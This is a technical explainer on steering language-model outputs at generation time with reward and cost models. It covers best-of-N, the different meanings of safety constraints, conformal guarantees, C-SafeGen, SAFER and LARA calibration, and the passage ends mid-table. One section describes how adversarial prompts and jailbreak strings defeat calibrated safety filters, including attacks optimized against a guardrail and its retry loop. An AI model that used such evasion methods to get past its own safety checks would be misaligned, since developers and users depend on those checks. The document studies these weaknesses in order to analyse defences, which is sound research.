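# Constrained decoding with separate reward and cost models

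## Background: reward, cost and the choice between training and search

Constrained decoding with a reward model and a cost model aims to make a language model's answers as helpful as possible while keeping their harm under a set limit, without changing the language model. The reward model is a learned scorer that rates how helpful a response is, and the cost model is another that rates how harmful it is. A search procedure uses the two scores to steer the text as the language model writes it, or to choose among finished drafts. Both scorers come from work on training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model to maximize helpfulness under a limit on harm, which is the same problem that constrained decoding addresses through search.

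The term "constrained decoding" has an older use that can mislead readers. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, reserves it for formal requirements, such as output that must be valid JSON or contain a certain word. A parser can check such a requirement exactly and block every token that would break it. No parser can check for harm, so the constraint here relies on a learned estimate of harm and is only as accurate as that estimate.

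### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the prompt x and whatever text exists so far, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. A sampling program draws one token, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

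p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of one, the program samples from the model's own distribution, and in the limit of zero it always picks the most likely token.

Because sampling is random, the same prompt yields different responses on different runs, and the differences can matter for safety. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B as their starting model partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers. A search procedure depends on this variation because it needs different answers to choose from.

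Generating text one token at a time also makes it hard to judge early whether a response will be harmful. A sentence that opens with "Pour petrol into the nest" looks like dangerous advice, but it might turn out to be a warning if it continues "and you will probably burn the house down, so don't".

### Two scorers learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard family of methods for fitting a language model to human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The data are mostly comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

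A reward model turns these choices into a number r(x, y) for each prompt and response. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance, and one with a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Dai and colleagues built their reward model from a 7-billion-parameter language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

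Reward and cost are scored separately because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed, well-organized answer is more helpful in the narrow sense, but a refusal is less harmful. Annotators who must pick a single winner have to decide for themselves how to weigh the two, and they will decide differently. The team therefore asked for separate rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. This is an improvement, but 67% agreement still leaves the standard of harm imprecise.

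The cost model c(x, y) learns from the harm rankings in the same way, with the more harmful response as the "winner". The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt would leave the predicted choices unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove this, and also prove that such a shift doesn't change the best policy when the aim is to maximize reward with a penalty for drifting from the original model. But the shift does change which responses satisfy a constraint such as "cost at most 0", so the cost model needs something besides comparisons to fix where 0 is.

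Dai and colleagues used a second kind of label to make zero cost the threshold between safe and unsafe responses. Annotators marked each response safe or unsafe, and a safe response had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. An extra term in the training objective pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. This is like comparing every response with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is exactly 0. In the conference version of the paper, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain that they added the term because conventional preference models struggle to capture a threshold.

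The comparison with the borderline response treats σ(c) as the probability that a response is unsafe, so a high cost can mean that an annotator would very likely object. The pairwise rankings treat a high cost as a sign of worse harm. A cost of 6 could therefore reflect a high probability of objection, more serious harm, or both.

Some later work trains the cost model without safety labels. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deliberately train it on comparisons alone, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, also use the plain Bradley-Terry objective. By the argument above, incidental features of training then determine where zero falls, so a limit of 0 in those experiments may not separate safe responses from unsafe ones.

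Even with the labels, the scorers make many mistakes. On held-out pairs, the reward models of Dai and colleagues ranked the two responses as the annotators had 74 to 78% of the time, and their cost models did so 70 to 76% of the time. The cost models were more accurate at the cruder task of putting a response on the correct side of zero. They did this for 96% of responses in the first round of the project and about 85% in the two later rounds, when the prompts included deliberate attacks.

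### The constrained problem

A policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Write p for the policy of the reference model, the frozen language model that supplies the text, and q for some other policy that might replace it. The constrained problem is to choose q so as to

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where E is an average over prompts and over the responses that q gives to them. The cost limit d is the largest average cost allowed, and the positive number β sets how heavily departures from the reference model count against q.

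This is the *Safe RLHF* problem in the neater form that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues give it. In 2023, Dai and colleagues started with a stricter limit that applied to every response. They switched to limiting the average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every response is safe. They then set d to 0 in their first round and to −3 in the next two, so that the average response had to be well inside the safe region. Their models are long outdated, but methods published in 2026 still start from this formulation.

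The remaining piece is the KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) · log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence of q from the reference model p is the average, over responses sampled from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under q to its probability under p. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If q assigns zero probability to responses that make up half of p's probability and doubles the probability of all others, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If q can produce a response that p cannot, the divergence is infinite, so a solution to the problem can only redistribute probability among responses the reference model can already produce.

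According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, preserves variety, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The first purpose matters most here because a reward model learns from responses that some language model produced, and its scores for very different text are extrapolation.

### The tilted distribution

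Leave the cost limit aside for a moment and let s(x, y) be any score. The policy that maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence has an exact formula:

q*(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(s(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This is the tilted distribution. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and divides by Z(x), the sum of all these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why it is the best policy, substitute it into the definition of the KL divergence and rearrange. For any q and a fixed prompt,

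E[s] − β · KL(q ‖ p) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q*.

A smaller β makes the tilt steeper. With β = 1, a two-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 7.4, and with β = 0.5 it multiplies them by about 55. A very large β leaves the reference model almost unchanged, and as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring response.

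Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues show that the solution is still a tilted distribution when the cost limit is restored, provided some policy can keep the average cost strictly below the limit. Its score is now the reward minus a weight times the cost.

The target q* is known exactly, but it is impractical to sample from directly because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. Practical methods therefore approximate the target, through either training or search. Training changes the model's weights until ordinary sampling gives something close to q*. Search leaves the weights unchanged and does extra computation for each prompt.

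### Best-of-N

The simplest search method, best-of-N, draws N complete responses from the reference model, scores each, and returns the highest-scoring one. With N = 1, this is ordinary sampling. Increasing N selects more strongly for high scores, much as decreasing β does, but best-of-N does not in general produce exactly the tilted distribution.

Finding a rare response takes many samples. If the reference model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, ten samples have about a 10% chance of including it, and a hundred samples have about a 63% chance. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states that, in the ideal case, sampling with a large enough N will find the best response, provided the reward and cost models are accurate and the reference model can produce that response. The accuracy figures above show how far real reward and cost models are from that ideal.

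Welleck and colleagues classify best-of-N as a meta-generation algorithm, meaning a program that calls a text generator as a subroutine. Best-of-N needs only finished text from the language model, so it works even on a model available only through an API. Other methods intervene at each token and need the model's next-token probabilities, which commercial providers increasingly withhold.

### Why solve the problem at generation time

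Fine-tuning is expensive, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues stress that a developer may have to repeat it for each application, user group and change in safety requirements. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, keeps four models in memory at once: the policy being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a model that estimates future reward. Adding a harm constraint means keeping the cost model in memory too.

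Search leaves the language model's weights unchanged. If developers discover a new kind of harm, they can retrain only the cost model. They can also adjust the limit d for each deployment, so one copy of the language model could serve a children's homework site under a strict limit and a pest-control firm under a looser one. Fine-tuning, by contrast, builds a single limit into the policy's weights.

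Search still needs both the reward model and the cost model, and therefore the human labels used to train them; Dai and colleagues employed 70 annotators. It also replaces the computation of a one-time training run with extra computation for every answer, since best-of-N generates N responses and discards all but one. Developers can also combine training and search. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes running best-of-N on a model that has already had safety fine-tuning, which then serves as the reference model.

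For example, suppose a user asks how to remove a wasp nest and the cost limit is d = 0. To keep the example small, assume the reference model can write only four different answers. The probability column shows how often it writes each one.

| Response | Probability | Reward r | Cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refusal | 0.30 | 1 | −2 |
| 2. Careful advice | 0.40 | 3 | −1 |
| 3. Effective but risky method | 0.20 | 5 | +2 |
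| 4. Reckless method | 0.10 | 6 | +6 |

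## What it can mean to satisfy a safety constraint

Multiplying each cost in the wasp-nest table by its probability gives −0.6, −0.4, +0.4 and +0.6, so the reference model's expected cost is 0. With a limit of d = 0, the model satisfies the constraint before any search, even though it recommends a risky or reckless method 30% of the time.

The constraint limits an average, so there is no contradiction. But someone who hears that a system "satisfies its safety constraint" will probably assume a stronger guarantee, and researchers use the phrase for several different conditions.

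### Four constraints

In the table below, ε is a small failure rate that the developer is willing to allow, such as 0.05.

| Constraint | Condition | Reference model on the wasp-nest prompt, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost over prompts and responses | E[c(x, y)] ≤ d | Met, if this is the only prompt |
| Expected cost for each prompt | average of c(x, y) over responses ≤ d, for every x | Met |
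| Chance constraint | P(c(x, y) > d) ≤ ε | Broken for any ε below 0.30 |
| Almost-sure constraint | P(c(x, y) ≤ d) = 1 | Broken |

The two expected-cost constraints are no longer equivalent when there is more than one prompt. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of a model that answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which is below the limit of 0, but the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation" because extra caution on one prompt offsets harm on another.

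Peng and colleagues saw this in practice in experiments with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one model whose average cost was already below 0 although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost constraint did not make it safer, because the constraint was already met. They then replaced the cost with max(c, 0), so that very safe responses could not offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe responses fell. On the wasp-nest prompt, this corrected cost averages 1.0 instead of 0.

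Neither expected-cost constraint controls how often a response goes over the limit. A limit on the average only loosely controls the probability of harmful responses, although Dai and colleagues describe d as a way to control it. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves this with an example. Suppose a harm score is never negative, its average may not exceed 0.05, and any single score above 0.1 is unacceptable. If just under half of the cases score slightly above 0.1 and the rest score 0, the average stays within its limit while almost half of the cases are unacceptable. Learned costs can also be negative, and then a limit on the average doesn't limit how many responses go over. For example, if 99% of responses cost 1 and the other 1% cost −99, the average is 0.

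A chance constraint accounts for how often violations happen but not how severe they are, so it treats the risky method (cost 2) and the reckless one (cost 6) the same. Developers who care about severity can instead limit the average cost over the worst cases, called the conditional value at risk. For the wasp-nest prompt, the worst 10% of responses have an average cost of 6, and the worst 30% average about 3.3.

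The almost-sure constraint implies all the others in the table. To meet it here, a policy must never give the risky or the reckless answer. If it keeps the other two answers in their original proportions, it refuses 43% of the time and gives careful advice 57% of the time, and the average reward drops from 3.1 to about 2.1. Search has an advantage over training here because a program can compare each finished response with the limit and discard any that exceed it. Training needs a gradient, and the step from "under the limit" to "over the limit" has no useful one, so Entesari and Fazlyab substitute a smoother upper bound when they fine-tune under a chance constraint.

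Confidence levels can also be misread. In their 2025 work on high-confidence constraints, Chittepu and colleagues aim for a high probability that the trained model's *average* cost is under the limit. That probability reflects chance variation in the data used for the safety test. A 95% confidence level therefore does not mean that 95% of responses are safe, and even complete certainty about the average would not rule out the 30% in the example.

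### Measured cost and actual harm

All four conditions refer to c, a number that a neural network produces. Whether people would judge the response harmful is a separate matter.

Suppose the cost model wrongly scores the effective but risky method at −0.5 instead of +2. A filter at d = 0 then removes only the reckless method. Every remaining response has a modelled cost below 0, so the almost-sure constraint holds, but 22% of those responses (0.20 out of 0.90) recommend the risky method. If the system then returns the draft with the highest reward, it picks the risky method whenever a draft recommends it, a failure called safety hacking.

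Annotators often disagree about safety, so the true criterion is itself somewhat imprecise. Still, a panel's judgment of a response and a network's prediction of that judgment are different things, and a report that "100% of responses met the constraint" means little unless readers know which one the figure refers to.

### When no draft passes

A filter may reject every draft, so the meaning of the constraint depends partly on what the system does when that happens. On the wasp-nest prompt, the chance that all N drafts exceed the limit is 0.3^N, or 2.7% with three drafts and 0.8% with four.

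If every draft violates the constraint, the decoder could return the one with the lowest cost. The user always gets an answer, but the almost-sure constraint becomes a chance constraint, with a failure rate that depends on the prompt. If an attack raises the share of bad drafts from 30% to 95%, four drafts will all fail 81% of the time.

The decoder could ask the language model for a refusal, but that refusal is also sampled text and needs checking. Or it could abstain by returning a fixed message that the developer wrote in advance. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) mix an abstention message into the language model's distribution with a small fixed weight and give it the best possible score, so that an acceptable output always exists. They are concerned with false statements, and an abstention contains none. Abstaining is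 less clearly acceptable when the concern is harm, because a fixed message may be a bad reply to someone who has just taken an overdose.

Abstaining also makes the system less useful. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets several filtering thresholds at once on data from the *Safe RLHF* project and assigns a cost to each action the system can take when a filter trips. In its introductory example, the safety budget caps the cost of abstaining, and the procedure makes the safety filter as strict as that budget allows. The guarantee therefore limits how much the filter interferes but doesn't limit how much harm gets past it.

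There is a minimum to how much a system must withhold. Suppose it draws one response per prompt, a share μ of all responses is bad, and the developer wants at most a share α of the returned ones to be bad. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that even a perfect filter must then abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of prompts. With μ = 0.30 and α = 0.05 this is 26%. Real filters also withhold some good responses, so they abstain more. Extra drafts help only because they may give the filter something better to return.

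### From "the constraint holds" to "the output is safe"

To make this step, someone has to accept all of the following:

1. The constraint applies to single responses, or the share that may exceed the limit is small enough to live with.
2. A cost under d means that people would judge the response safe, even for the unusual responses that search tends to pick.
3. Those people's judgment covers the harms that matter where the system is in use.
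4. Whatever the system returns when every draft fails is safe as well.
5. The program that actually runs does what the proof assumes.
6. The prompts that arrive resemble the prompts behind the evidence.

A mathematical proof can establish that responses stay under the cost limit, but it usually assumes that staying under the limit means the responses are safe. For example, *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves an almost-sure result for a given cost function. Developers can measure how closely the cost matches human judgment, and a statistical method can turn those measurements into a guarantee.

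### Guarantees calibrated on held-out data

The method is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed for prediction models in general. It works like this for a safety filter. The developer collects n prompts that played no part in training, runs the system on each at different levels of strictness t, and pays people to label the answers. Let Lᵢ(t) be 1 if the answer to prompt i at strictness t is harmful, and 0 if it isn't. The developer then picks the least strict t for which

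(L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 counts the answer to the next, unseen prompt as harmful. With 500 labelled prompts and α = 0.05, the rule tolerates at most 24 harmful answers. A stricter limit requires more labelling. With α = 0.001, the rule needs at least 999 labelled prompts, even if none of the answers is harmful.

This rule guarantees that the probability of a harmful answer to the next prompt is at most α. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the n calibration prompts and the new one would not change the probability of the sequence. Prompts drawn independently from a fixed distribution satisfy this assumption. Under exchangeability, the new prompt is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 prompts, so its expected loss is the average loss over all of them, which the rule keeps at or below α.

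The proof also requires that the loss never rise as the filter gets stricter. This holds if the system draws one response and either returns it or abstains, but it can fail when the system chooses among several drafts. A stricter filter might remove a harmless draft that would have had the highest reward, so that the system instead returns a harmful draft with a mistakenly low cost. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the true risk can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They fix this by assigning each setting the worst loss found at that setting or any stricter one. Emmenegger and colleagues had the same problem when they calibrated a sampling distribution, and they solved it the same way. Calibrating a search that filters and then ranks will require a similar correction.

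The guarantee holds even with a poor cost model, provided that the labels come from people, but a poor model requires a stricter filter. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also shows this effect. It calibrates machine ratings against human ones, and the more closely the two agree, the less sampling it takes to get a response within the risk limit.

α still limits an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, notes that the expectation is taken over both the calibration data and the test case. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. If 95% of users ask about cooking and get harmless answers, and 5% ask about pesticides and always get dangerous ones, a target of 5% is met. In the terms of the table above, this is a chance constraint pooled over all prompts, so it gives no guarantee for any particular prompt or topic.

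### C-SafeGen and SAFER

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies these ideas to text generation. The system has no reward model. It tries to remove the unsafe part of the language model's distribution and keep the rest, using a guardrail model, a classifier that assigns probabilities to "safe" and to various kinds of harm.

The language model writes one claim at a time, where a claim ends roughly at a full stop or a new line. After each claim, the guardrail scores the text so far. If the score for "safe" does not exceed the score for the most likely kind of harm by a set margin, the program goes back to the end of the previous claim and samples again. After too many retries, it alters the language model's stored internal state to get a different continuation.

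Kang and colleagues state that, without this last step, the output follows the reference distribution restricted to safe responses. They assume that an unsafe beginning always makes the whole response unsafe, which is doubtful for a text such as "Some people pour petrol into the nest. Never do this." But the result does not follow even with that assumption. Suppose half of all responses open by recommending a professional and always continue safely, while the other half open with a do-it-yourself method and continue safely only 10% of the time. Do-it-yourself openings then make up 9% of safe responses, but the program produces them 50% of the time because it accepts either opening and then retries only the next claim. These risky openings lead to more retries, and each retry is another chance for the guardrail to miss an unsafe claim.

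The safety certificate is a separate result, and it is weaker than its wording suggests. As worded, the theorem states that the risk of a single output stays below a computed bound with high probability, but the proof uses inequalities that bound an average. An average risk of 0.10 could mean that every output has a risk of 0.10, or that one in ten has a risk of 1 and the rest have none. "Risk" here is the probability of harm according to the guardrail, so the certificate covers only measured safety.

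Kang and colleagues tested their method on Llama models listed at 8 and 13 billion parameters, using two collections of harmful requests with attack strings attached. At a target of 0.10, average risk stayed below the target in every configuration tested. The method took about 7 seconds per prompt, or under 5 with caching. Picking the safest of ten complete drafts took over 40 seconds and left a higher average risk. By default, the guardrail that rejects claims during generation also grades the final text, so the low scores are partly a result of the setup. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the classifier and may fail when prompts change.

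*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) is closer in design to best-of-N with a filter. It first uses labelled questions to find how many answers the system must sample so that the chance of getting no correct answer is at most a. If no number under a preset cap is enough, the system abstains. Conformal risk control then sets a filter that removes the correct answers with probability at most b, so the overall chance of a miss is at most a + b − ab. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, this bound is 14.5%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model missed on 13.2% of trivia questions.

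SAFER's guarantee doesn't extend to filtering out harmful responses. SAFER succeeds if the set it returns contains at least one correct answer, even if the rest are wrong, whereas a safety filter fails if it lets through one bad response.

### Why adversarial prompts break the guarantee

Exchangeability assumes that the next prompt is drawn from the same pool as the earlier ones, which fails when an attacker chooses the prompt. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 1% of ordinary prompts, the rate its certificate allows. An attacker who finds one of those prompts can send it repeatedly or post it online, and the failure rate among the people who copy it may be close to 100%. The certificate is still correct, but it covers only prompts drawn from the original pool.

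Angelopoulos and colleagues analyze how the guarantee changes when new prompts differ from the calibration data. For an arbitrary change, the bound on risk grows with the total variation distance between the old and new prompts, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. Strings of gibberish that switch off a model's refusals almost never occur in ordinary traffic, so when the new prompts contain them, the distance is near its maximum of 1 and the bound is useless. If the developer knows how much more common each kind of prompt has become, reweighting the calibration data restores the guarantee, but it can't account for prompts that could never have appeared in that data. The developer can also calibrate against the worst case in a set of alterations, such as a fixed list of disguises for each request, but the guarantee then covers only the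 attacks in that set.

C-SafeGen's tests included attacks, but Kang and colleagues optimized the attack strings against the language model alone. Someone who optimized against the language model, guardrail and retry loop together would produce different kinds of prompts.

The losses can be large even when an attack isn't tailored to the defence. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a small classifier trained on plainly worded prompts assigned the right safety category to 79% of such prompts, but only 59% of adversarial rewrites. Even without an attacker, when Kotte calibrated a filter on one dataset and used it on another, in tasks such as question answering, the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold during use did not fix this.

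Because attack strategies keep changing, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) uses conformal statistics to warn of new attack sources rather than to provide a safety guarantee. The method tests whether incoming prompts could still have come from any of the sources in the calibration data. A warning can show a developer that an old guarantee no longer applies, but a new one requires fresh labels, and attackers may change strategies again before the developer has them.

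## Putting a price on cost: the multiplier at generation time

A limit on average cost is hard to apply directly at generation time because it concerns the whole distribution of responses, while a decoder has only one prompt and a handful of drafts. The standard solution from constrained optimization is to replace the limit with a penalty. Every response gets the combined score r − λc, where the multiplier λ is how many points of reward offset one point of cost. Any search method that maximizes a single score can use this one, but the developer must still find the λ that matches the limit d.

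### From a limit to a price

Take any policy q and any λ ≥ 0, and subtract a charge for going over the limit from the objective:

L(q, λ) = E[r] − β · KL(q ‖ p) − λ · (E[c] − d)

This is the Lagrangian. If q keeps its average cost within the limit, E[c] − d is zero or negative, so the last term is zero or positive and L is at least as large as the true objective. Let g(λ) be the highest value L reaches over all policies, including those that break the limit. No policy within the limit can score higher than g(λ) on the true objective, whatever λ is.

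Working out g(λ) is easy because the limit has disappeared. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, and the rest is the unconstrained problem from the background section with s = r − λc as the score. Its solution is the tilted distribution

q_λ(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z_λ(x)

and its value for each prompt is β log Z_λ(x). Averaging over prompts gives

g(λ) = β · E[log Z_λ(x)] + λd

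where Z_λ(x) is the average of exp((r − λc) / β) over responses from the reference model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derived this closed form as a shortcut for training. It turns a search over all possible policies into a search over one number.

The derivatives of g show how to run that search:

g′(λ) = d − (average cost under q_λ)

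g″(λ) = (variance of the cost under q_λ, averaged over prompts) / β

A variance is never negative, so g is convex and any local minimum is a global minimum. For the same reason, the average cost under q_λ never rises as λ increases, and it strictly falls if the responses to at least one prompt differ in cost.

If the average cost at λ = 0 is already within the limit, the right multiplier is zero. Otherwise, λ must increase until the average cost equals d. At that point the last term of the Lagrangian is zero, so the objective of q_λ equals g(λ), the upper bound for every policy within the limit. Since q_λ is itself within the limit, it is the best such policy. Binary search finds this λ quickly because the average cost never rises as λ increases.

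The argument requires bounded scores, so that Z_λ is finite and the derivatives exist, and a strictly feasible policy, meaning one with finite KL divergence from the reference model and an average cost strictly below d. As λ grows, the tilted distribution shifts toward the least harmful responses the reference model can write, and its average cost approaches a floor. For any limit d above that floor, some finite λ is enough. In the wasp-nest example the floor is −2, the cost of a refusal. With d = −2, only a policy that always refuses would qualify, and no finite λ produces one.

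### The wasp nest with β = 1

The table below applies the formula to the four wasp-nest responses at several prices.

| λ | Refusal | Careful advice | Risky method | Reckless method | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 38% | 51% | 3.70 | 5.27 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 47% | 38% | 7% | 0.57 | 3.83 |
| 0.647 | 11% | 56% | 30% | 3% | 0.00 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 19% | 68% | 13% | 0.3% | −0.79 | 2.88 |

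With λ = 0, responses sampled from the tilted distribution recommend the reckless method about half the time. To meet the limit d = 0, a binary search for λ between 0 and 1 first tries 0.5, where the average cost is too high. It then tries 0.75, where the average cost is −0.30, and 0.625, where it is 0.07. After ten halvings, the search has narrowed λ to within about 0.001 of 0.647.

At this multiplier the average cost is 0, as required, but 33% of responses exceed the limit, compared with 30% for the reference model, whose average cost is also 0. The optimal policy raises the average reward from 3.1 to 3.47, partly by refusing less often and recommending the risky method more often. The expected-cost constraint permits this change, so maximizing reward produces it.

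The multiplier also measures how much the limit reduces helpfulness. Loosening d by a small amount raises the best achievable objective by λ times that amount, so moving the wasp-nest limit from 0 to 0.1 raises it by about 0.06 points.

Even with many prompts there is only one λ, because the single constraint applies to the average cost over all of them. Using one λ therefore allows the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described, especially on prompts where harmful answers earn high reward. Enforcing a limit on each prompt would require a separate λ for each.

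### LARA: calibrating the price

Chittepu and colleagues bring this method to generation time in their 2026 paper, under the name Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA). LARA supplies a score and leaves the choice of decoder open. Calibration works as follows:

1. Draw K responses from the reference model for each prompt in a calibration set, and score every response with the reward model and the cost model.
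2. For a candidate λ, weight each prompt's drafts in proportion to exp((r − λc) / β), take the weighted average of their costs, and average the result over prompts.
3. If this estimate is above d, raise λ. If it is below, lower λ. Repeat by binary search, within a preset range from 0 to Λ.
4. Pass r − λc to the decoder as its score.

The scores don't change during the search for λ, so the heavy computation happens only once. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety-training dataset, with 20 responses to each. To guard against a mismatch between these prompts and later ones, they recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamplings of the calibration set, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results. They offer this deliberately high value as a rule of thumb, without a proof.

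Their finite-sample theorem covers the plain estimate. If the scores are bounded, the best λ lies strictly inside the search range, and g curves upward by at least some minimum amount throughout that range, then the estimated λ is close to the true one with high probability. One part of the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of prompts. Another part shrinks with the square root of K, the number of drafts per prompt, so adding prompts doesn't reduce the error caused by too few drafts.

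The theorem shows that the method converges, but its constants are too large to guarantee a calibration's accuracy in practice. The part of the error that depends on K includes a factor of exp(4(R + ΛC) / β), where R and C are the largest absolute reward and cost. In the wasp-nest example, R and C are both 6. With β = 1 and a search range up to 2, a meaningful guarantee would require more than 10^60 drafts per prompt.

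Huang and colleagues offer more practical evidence from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. They estimated λ from 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each, then fine-tuned the model at several values of λ. The estimates predicted the resulting improvements in the safety score well. The estimate stabilized with about 600 prompts, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt it was too high, especially under strict limits. LARA's 20 responses are few by that standard, though an overestimated λ errs on the side of caution.

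### Where the limit comes from

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, which Chittepu and colleagues first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They set the limit d to −4 for Llama, which gave a λ of about 0.6, and to 0.8 for Qwen, which gave a λ of about 2.0. The limits differ because the Llama model already had a low average cost, while the Qwen model needed a higher limit.

Neither number marks a boundary between safe and unsafe, because the team trained its cost models on comparisons alone, which leaves the zero arbitrary. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by stating the limit relative to the reference model. They require the average cost to fall by at least a margin b:

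E[c] under q ≤ E[c] under p − b

Moving the zero point changes both sides of the constraint equally, so its position no longer matters. However, the constraint now requires only an improvement of a certain size, so the improved responses may still be unsafe.

### Results across decoders

Chittepu and colleagues tested the combined score with best-of-N (N = 20) and with three token-level decoders, ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, which score prefixes and adjust the next-token probabilities. The calibration argument applies to complete responses, so they call λ only a heuristic for the token-level decoders. They compared λ = 0, the calibrated value, and a higher value (2.0 for Llama, 3.0 for Qwen).

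They first graded the answers to 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts with a separate reward model and cost model from the *Safe RLHF* project. For Llama, best-of-N with the calibrated multiplier λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best among the search methods, though Safe RLHF training did better. At λ = 0, best-of-N returned very harmful answers, and at λ = 2.0 it lost helpfulness and gained little safety. All three token-level decoders were less helpful but also less harmful than the reference model without search. CD-Q was the least harmful of the three, and its harm fell steadily as λ rose.

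The team then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rate the same answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The ranking of the methods was broadly similar, but both ratings for best-of-N barely changed across the three multiplier values. If these ratings are accurate, the multiplier made almost no difference to best-of-N, the method for which its theoretical justification is strongest.

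Chittepu and colleagues attribute this result to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Across all methods and multiplier values, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the separate reward and cost models. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities into one overall judgment, so its ratings cannot show one being traded for the other. Other research makes this plausible. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, reports that they often conflate distinct criteria such as fluency and relevance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time for the same reason.

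This explanation is incomplete, though. GPT-4o-mini's harm ratings fell as λ rose for all three token-level decoders, so they can reflect the effect of λ. The change in best-of-N may have been too small to show up in them. According to the team's own cost model, raising λ from 0 to about 0.6 lowered the average cost of best-of-20 on Llama from −3.50 to −4.13. The separate reward and cost models aren't a neutral check either, since they come from the same research group as the BeaverTails data behind LARA's scorers. Human ratings would help settle the matter, but the paper has none.

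### Best-of-N does not sample from the tilted distribution

Chittepu and colleagues derive the expected-cost interpretation of the calibrated λ for the tilted distribution, but best-of-N follows a different distribution. They still write that the interpretation is exact for samplers of complete responses, and they name best-of-N as an example.

The wasp nest shows how much this can matter. At λ = 0.647, the four responses have these combined scores:

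| Response | r − λc |
|---|---|
| 1. Refusal | 2.29 |
| 2. Careful advice | 3.65 |
| 3. Risky method | 3.71 |
| 4. Reckless method | 2.12 |

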